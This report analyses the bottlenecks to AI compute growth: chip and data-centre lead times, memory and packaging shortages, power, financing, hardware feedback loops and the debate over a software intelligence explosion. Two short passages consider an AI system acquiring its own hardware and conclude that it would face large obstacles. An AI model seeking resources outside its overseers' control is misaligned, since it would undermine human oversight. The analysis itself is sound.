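A customer who rents compute uses chips that already exist. A developer that needs more than providers can spare has to buy its own chips, and at larger scales somebody has to build data centres, power stations and chip factories. Each step lengthens the lead time, the delay between deciding to obtain hardware and being able to use it. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025.

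| What has to happen | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
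| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The dollar figures are one developer's investment in compute, not the price of each building. The six-month figure for buying GPUs applies to tens of thousands of them. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 Nvidia A100s to a cluster. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs usually need a new data centre.

Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Most of the equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers 12 to 18 months after an order, and the factory then has to install it and learn to make chips with few defects. Building a new factory takes longer. Construction alone took about two and a half years on average in the United States between 2010 and 2020, and permits can add several more years.

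### Why longer lead times should slow growth

Epoch AI argued that these delays would slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows how much a far larger AI system would earn, so investors prefer to expand in stages and see the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the lead time, so investors wait longer for results at each stage. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

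If investors expand compute tenfold at each stage and finish one stage before starting the next, compute grows 4.6-fold a year when a stage takes a year and a half, 2.5-fold when it takes two and a half years, and 1.7-fold when it takes four and a half. Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Simply extrapolating that growth gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and allowing for longer lead times delayed it to about 2035.

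The leading developers have not slowed down yet. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. One reason is that investors paid for new data centres while the developers' revenue was still small. Another is that developers can rent chips that cloud companies ordered long before.

Epoch AI also acknowledged that lead times could shrink. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days instead of the usual one or two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up a project it considered urgent. Epoch AI thought it plausible that a tenfold increase would add only four months to lead times, but still expected a slowdown.

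### The largest data centres

Data centres are among the faster things to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them using satellite images and permits. Epoch AI (2025) also found that a site can reach a gigawatt (GW) in two years or less.

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had no computing capacity in February 2025. It had about 280,000 H100e by October and 560,000 by the following April. Epoch AI expected 1.1 million from July 2026, though it had earlier projected 1.4 million for 2026. In 2025, Meta's Hyperion site seemed likely to be completed in late 2029 or 2030, but the current estimate is 2028.

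In November 2026, the AI data center with the most power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site can supply 1,037 megawatts (MW) to its computing hardware, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. One in five of these estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest under construction and should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

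The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt, which is why Colossus 2 has more compute than New Carlisle despite using less power. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents.

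Even Colossus 2 holds less than 3% of the world's AI compute. A developer that wants to grow quickly therefore builds at several sites at once, and the supply of chips or electricity is more likely than construction time at any one site to limit total growth.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip has three main components. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and manufacturers print them on silicon discs called wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked chips, holds a model's weights. Advanced packaging joins the two with very fine wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

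Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, computers and network equipment used most of the remaining logic. AI companies could therefore get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but getting more memory or packaging required new production lines.

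Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC increased its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from techsoda, reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026 and the shortfall to narrow from about 20% of demand to 10% over the year. Capacity was still tight in July, according to Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026).

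Memory then became the main constraint. HBM rose from half of an AI chip's component cost at the beginning of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and customers were offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Producing one wafer of HBM takes as much factory capacity as three wafers of ordinary server memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*.

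Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks the wider memory shortage will be at its worst until mid-2027 and that supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. Parekh quotes press reports that Nvidia has asked TSMC to consider making memory.

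During 2026, advanced logic chips became scarce too. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and AI companies compete with phone makers for its capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated in March that AI would take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. After that, AI companies will gain little more capacity by outbidding other customers, and further growth will need new factories or better chips.

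According to Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers in December that the company had no spare wafers. He blamed a shortage of chipmaking machines, in front of the heads of three companies that make them. Wei had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but ASML's long delivery times support his explanation. If an upgrade takes two years, machines that TSMC orders now will not add much to chip output until the end of 2028.

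Shortages of smaller parts can also delay finished chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, needs more wafers and packaging from TSMC but is also short of optical components and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). Despite these shortages, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful model.

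### Electricity and places to build

Electricity shortages depend more on location. A developer can connect a data centre to the public grid, which may require new power lines and years of waiting, or generate electricity on site. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects of over 100 MW announced since 2021. Developers of the largest projects plan to build and run their own off-grid power supplies.

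A private power supply avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the developer still has to obtain generators. Large American power stations have historically taken two to six years to build. *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026) reports that manufacturers of big gas turbines have order backlogs of several years and that a large transformer takes more than a year to make. Smaller generators arrive sooner but usually produce more expensive electricity. AI companies can often afford it because the chips cost far more than the power equipment. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview, reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add enough power, about 20 GW a year, and thinks logic and memory chips will be the limits by 2030.

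Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was less confident about the sites. In September 2026 he told analysts, "We can ship significantly more," but doubted that customers could use the chips in time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Delays in building data centres also contributed to the surplus of Nvidia chips that appeared in late November. Chips can therefore go unsold in one place during an industry-wide shortage.

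Local opposition can stop a project that has money and chips. In September 2025, Google withdrew its plan for a data centre in Indianapolis just before the city council was due to vote. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the following month after residents objected. Residents often worry about electricity bills, water and noise. So far, companies have generally been able to build elsewhere, and Microsoft's Fairwater site is in the same county as Caledonia. But cancelling a project causes delays, because a site with permits and a large power connection is hard to replace (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

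### How a 2024 projection has held up

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about ten thousand times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the first limit and chip production the second. The supply of training data and delays within a very large cluster would probably limit only somewhat larger runs.

Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and New Carlisle passed 1 GW in 2026. It also projected that American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW by 2030. The AI chips sold worldwide by January 2026 needed about 20 GW, including cooling and other equipment. If 72% of that was in the United States, matching the country's share of AI compute in general, American AI data centres had already reached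 about 14 GW.

Chip production is also on track to match Epoch AI's forecast, which was that one developer might be able to use 100 million H100e in a training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If the world's stock of 40 million H100e keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach nearly 900 million by the end of 2029. Epoch AI assumed that a developer could gather 10 to 40% of the supply, or 90 million to 360 million H100e.

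The compute used in the largest training runs would have to grow about threefold a year to rise from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. That is slower than it has grown since 2020, so the projection still looks reasonable. However, it had the bottlenecks in the wrong order, since memory and advanced wafers limit the industry more than electricity does in late 2026.

### Who pays for it

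New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e, when it had 700,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion. Most of the money has come from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Analysts' forecasts of the large cloud companies' 2026 investment rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

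These companies used to pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing 70% a year and their cash flow only 23%, so spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter. If both trends continued, the companies would need outside money or savings for 28% of their capital spending a year after that, and nearly half after two years.

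The crossover date varies widely by company. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already passed it by June 2026, while Microsoft would not reach it until the third quarter of 2028. All five companies were still profitable, because they pay for a data centre up front but accountants spread the cost over its useful life.

The companies have started to raise money elsewhere. In June, Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares, one of the largest share sales ever, and sold another $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Its share price fell 6% over the next month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds.

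AI developers with much smaller businesses can borrow too, if a larger company shares the risk. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan, including $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

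Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. The second rate is higher partly because those lenders will also be repaid last. Google provides similar support for another $15.2 billion of loans, which pay for five data centres. Both companies have good reason to help, since they profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs.

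Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. After a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, however, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck. Both can be right, because firms that rent out GPUs have weaker credit than Google. But the Anthropic deals show what lenders were willing to do in early 2026, and loans had become more expensive by November. If the cloud companies need to borrow half of what they spend, even the leading developers will depend on lenders staying confident.

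An AI system acting on its own behalf could not easily build its own hardware, because a large data centre needs permits, a power supply and lenders who know who will rent it. Epoch AI can also see data centres being built in satellite images.

### Could AI speed up the supply of hardware?

If AI systems did the work of the chip industry, better chips and more of them could lead to better AI, which could improve the industry further. Forethought describes two such feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and each chip gets better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running the factories, and the number of chips grows.

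| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | many months | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 100,000-fold on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate chip technology later than AI software. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices inside companies that don't develop AI, so there is less data to train AI on. Testing a new manufacturing method also requires physical experiments. AI would automate chip production last because it requires capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other areas of AI.

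The probabilities in the table ignore human obstacles such as regulation. They depend on how much output rises when the industry doubles its inputs. If output more than doubles, each doubling takes less time than the last. Historically, each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. Forethought expects fewer doublings, but still more than one, when the thinking doubles but the laboratories and equipment do not.

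Robots could increase chip production by building more factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many of both, and any improvement in their design raises output further. Raw materials could become harder to extract, although better methods have made up for this in the past.

### How far the loops could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room for better chips from their energy use. Landauer's limit, a result in physics, says that erasing one bit of information must use a minimum amount of energy. One joule can therefore pay for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in sixteen bits and puts out eight, so it erases at least eight. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps:

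$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20}\ \text{erasures per joule}}{10\ \text{erasures per operation}} = 3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations per joule}$$

Forethought assumes that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement before they reach the physical limit for chips that erase information. An H100 performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts, so its room for improvement is closer to ten-million-fold. Chips that avoid erasing information could exceed this limit, if anyone can build them.

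The present kind of chip technology can become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. The energy efficiency of AI chips improved by 28% a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take 21 years. Getting close to Landauer's limit would require technology that nobody has invented yet.

Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on how much energy the chips could use. It estimates that AI chips consumed 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Covering much more of the Earth with solar panels could increase the energy available to the economy by about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would multiply that by another billion.

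AI has already used a little of this room. In January 2026, AI chips running at full power needed 20 GW, about 0.6% of the world's average electricity generation. The estimates are very rough, and Forethought calls them a research note for discussion, but even with a tenfold error, physical limits on hardware would be too distant to slow anyone down in the next few years.

### How long the loops would take

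The chip technology loop could start to have an effect within about a year. It takes about 16 weeks from the start of logic fabrication until a chip ships, and installing the chips takes at least another three months. Training a new leading model on them takes about three more. Even if an AI could design a perfect chip almost instantly, it would take around ten months to get a better model trained on it.

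The effect could then be large, because most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. When the total stock grows 2.6-fold a year, factories add 1.6 H100e during the year for each one that existed at the start. If a new design doubled the computing power that factories got from the same wafers, packaging and memory, they would add 3.2 instead, and the stock would grow 4.2-fold that year. Only improvements that work with existing factory equipment could spread this quickly, since a new manufacturing process would first require factories to change their equipment.

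The chip production loop would start much more slowly. Enough robots could build ten factories at once, but none would produce a chip until it was finished. Each would also need lithography machines to print the circuits, and ASML already takes 12 to 18 months to deliver these. ASML and its suppliers would have to expand before they could make more. Power stations would need turbines and transformers from other factories with their own backlogs.

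AI might shorten these times. xAI built Colossus in between a third and a sixth of the usual time for a data centre, without help from robots. However, it used a disused appliance factory, and there are fewer shortcuts like this for chip factories because they need extremely clean rooms and specialised machines. AI could probably help sooner by reducing the number of defective chips or finding ways to make more chips with each machine, since neither requires a new building.

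Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI improves, and thinks growth could eventually become extremely fast because the physical limits are high. But the first round of growth has to use today's industry. Even if AI took over all of that industry's work at the end of 2026, nearly all the chips made before late 2028 would come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

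## Can better software make up for a fixed supply of hardware?

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Today's version of the argument is mostly about software. If AI systems can do AI research, they can find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Their developer can then run more AI researchers or train better ones, which find the next improvements sooner. New software can run on existing chips almost at once, so this loop would avoid the years it takes to build chip factories.

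AI systems already make some software improvements that get more out of existing hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol made several changes by itself that let the company's chips produce more output.

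Some of these gains will run out. Meta's chips ran at about 40% of their rated speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, so using them more efficiently could have made that training at most 2.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until that part reaches its limit. Progress then depends on the parts where AI helps less.

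The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research requires experiments, which need chips. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it and measure the result. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

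### How laboratories divide their research compute

Denain and Wu estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 already went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. AI systems that do research need inference compute, so they compete with experiments for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start of the year. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much any laboratory spends on AI systems that do research.

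OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of the company's research staff was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. At $3 an hour each, $600 would rent eight H100s around the clock, though the true number of chips is probably lower because customer prices include a profit margin. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

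The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than a year earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Chips already seemed scarce in August. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models that month for security reasons, the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

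### What the elasticity of substitution measures

If an AI developer has many more researchers but no more chips, its progress depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. An elasticity near zero means the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

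Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula that combines experimental compute *E* and research labour *L* into total research effort *F*:

$$F = \left(a\,E^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of experiments. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. For example, when σ and *a* are both 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is twice the starting level. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

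The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour increases and the chips stay the same, with labour and compute weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

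The second row is close to an estimate for American manufacturing. Epoch AI has used that estimate to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could not speed up progress as much as sixfold.

To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, Whitfill and Wu also need to know how research effort turns into better algorithms. They use the equation

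$$\text{improvement per year} = \theta \times A^{\varphi} \times F^{\lambda}$$

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and θ is a constant. As in the earlier model of parallel copies, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past improvements affect later ones. When *A* doubles, the yearly improvement also has to double just to keep the same percentage growth, and it has to more than double for growth to accelerate.

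Suppose that φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and AI systems do all the research. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually doubles too, so the yearly improvement in *A* rises by a factor of 2^(0.5 + 0.7), or 2.3. Growth accelerates because this factor is greater than 2, the factor by which *A* itself rose. If σ is 1, with equal weights, the factor is 1.8 and growth slows. If σ is below 1, effort eventually stops rising, the factor falls to 1.4 and growth slows further.

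With an elasticity below 1, acceleration can therefore last only until research effort nears its ceiling, unless φ is above 1. If φ were above 1, each improvement would make the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

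### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to GPU rents. Compute per employee rose by 2.58% for each 1% rise in that ratio. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean labour can easily replace compute, so a software explosion would be possible.

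Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of operations, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the best models as those models grow. They divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training, which gives the number of full-size experiments it could run. This lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

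The results differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, whereas a full-size experiment became more expensive. Staff's share of spending fell in both cases. If compute was getting cheaper, the fall means that companies replaced people with it. But if experiments were getting more expensive, companies spent more on them anyway, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

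The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs that year. If the true ratio was constant, this error would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be badly wrong.

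The assumption causes a particular problem for the second estimate because it implies that every company could always run exactly a third of a full-size experiment, so the number of experiments never changes. The result then depends almost entirely on whether headcount moved with wages and rents, after allowing for the size of training runs. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements.

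Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across all their checks, but their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, when they calculated compute prices differently. The lower figure is just below 1, so even the more optimistic version could have a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times current research effort, which would still allow a very large acceleration before the chips ran short.

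### Have past software gains depended on more hardware?

Software has improved quickly in the past, but developers were also adding chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If those gains were available at any scale, a developer with a fixed supply of chips could hope for similar gains in the future.

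Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by training small models with and without important innovations from that period. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so some of them overlapped. Even after adding estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better training data, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

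Most of the missing gain seems to appear only with more compute. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, a type of neural network that reads text one token at a time. Developers then switched to the transformer, the design behind current models. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that at that scale even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

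The other change that mattered more at large scale was a new recipe for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data, until DeepMind published a better balance in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain to this change and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted:

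$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The total gain, calculated from unrounded figures, is 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold. Moore's law, the historical trend of improvement in computer chips, would have given a 32-fold gain over ten years.

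If this pattern continues, fixed hardware would slow software progress too. A developer that switched to transformers and then stopped adding compute would have benefited only once. Later gains relative to LSTMs came partly from training larger transformers, so they reflect more hardware as well as new ideas. By the same method, software can appear to improve by 63% a year when researchers compare new models with LSTMs, and not at all when they compare them with ordinary transformers.

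The size of the effect is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to training runs about a million times larger. A small error in the trend would change the total a lot, and better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. Ho and colleagues had found that changes of this kind were negligible, though they fitted equations to published results and did not train the models themselves. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues also stops in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. They cite one estimate that this change was as beneficial as a tenfold increase in training compute.

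Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with fixed compute would have more reason to look for methods that work well at its own scale, as university laboratories do. A software explosion could then still happen, but researchers would have to look for different kinds of methods from those that have produced most of the gains so far.

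Dependence on scale would be a bigger handicap for an AI system that acquired its own hardware. Sixteen rented H100s used only for training can perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations in a month at 40% utilisation. Grok 4's training took about 30,000 times as many. The system could copy published methods and make its own software run faster, but it couldn't check whether a new training method works at the scale of the leading models.

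### Replies to the compute objection

Tom Davidson argues against a hard limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economic estimates of the elasticity for other industries imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times the current pace, and thinks AI research probably has a higher ceiling than most of these estimates suggest.

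One reason is that economists usually observe the ratio of labour to equipment varying by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labour by thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to do this in days or weeks. However, because the estimates are weak, the true ceiling for AI research could also be lower than in other industries.

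Davidson also points out that the economic estimates are about adding workers, not making them smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Their median answer was six times, which is a large gain from quality alone, though none of them has seen such a situation.

His most direct reply is that research needs experiments, not a fixed amount of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Whitfill and Wu object that better algorithms also make the leading model more capable. If researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as capable as the leading one, the same chips can run only as many useful experiments as before.

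Davidson answers that software progress has not slowed, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, which would imply that research effort fell along with the number of experiments. But it doesn't show what would happen with fixed hardware, because total experimental compute grew enormously over the same decade. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, so did the benefit of the methods that researchers had already found.

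How far better software can make up for a fixed supply of hardware depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Encouragingly, Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in models that are tiny by today's standards. But small experiments can also mislead. The scaling recipe used before Chinchilla came from experiments that were too small, among other errors, and it led developers to train models inefficiently until larger experiments corrected it. If AI systems doing research become steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, a fixed number of chips will provide more and more useful experiments. If they are only as good at this as people are, the supply of chips will still limit progress.

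Davidson thinks ceilings below 10 are implausible and doubts even a ceiling of 30. He argues that a company with unlimited intelligent labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise all its code. It might also improve AI in ways that need few experiments, such as writing better programs for directing existing models.

A recent test suggests that today's agents are still far from making such good use of extra effort. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model (described by Cunningham and colleagues). Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. This result is little evidence of how far much better AI researchers could get, but it means that running today's agents for longer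 soon stops helping.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case the limit would matter only in the later stages of an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. But where σ falls within his range matters fairly early. A thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1.

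### Capability and efficiency both have to improve

Even with enough chips for experiments, AI systems doing research would have to improve quickly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do per unit of compute. Earlier models of an intelligence explosion combined the two into one number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

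If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything else back. With *L* human researchers and a share α of tasks that AI can do, the most research possible with unlimited AI labour is

$$L \times (1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Tadepalli sets σ, which measures how easily one research task can replace another, at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research output can rise at most about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the maximum is about 370-fold. But if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow.

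Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A return above 1 means that each round of research pays for more than the next round. He estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, while research staff grow at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold:

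$$\text{efficiency return} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures give a return of 3.45, far above 1, but METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

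| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

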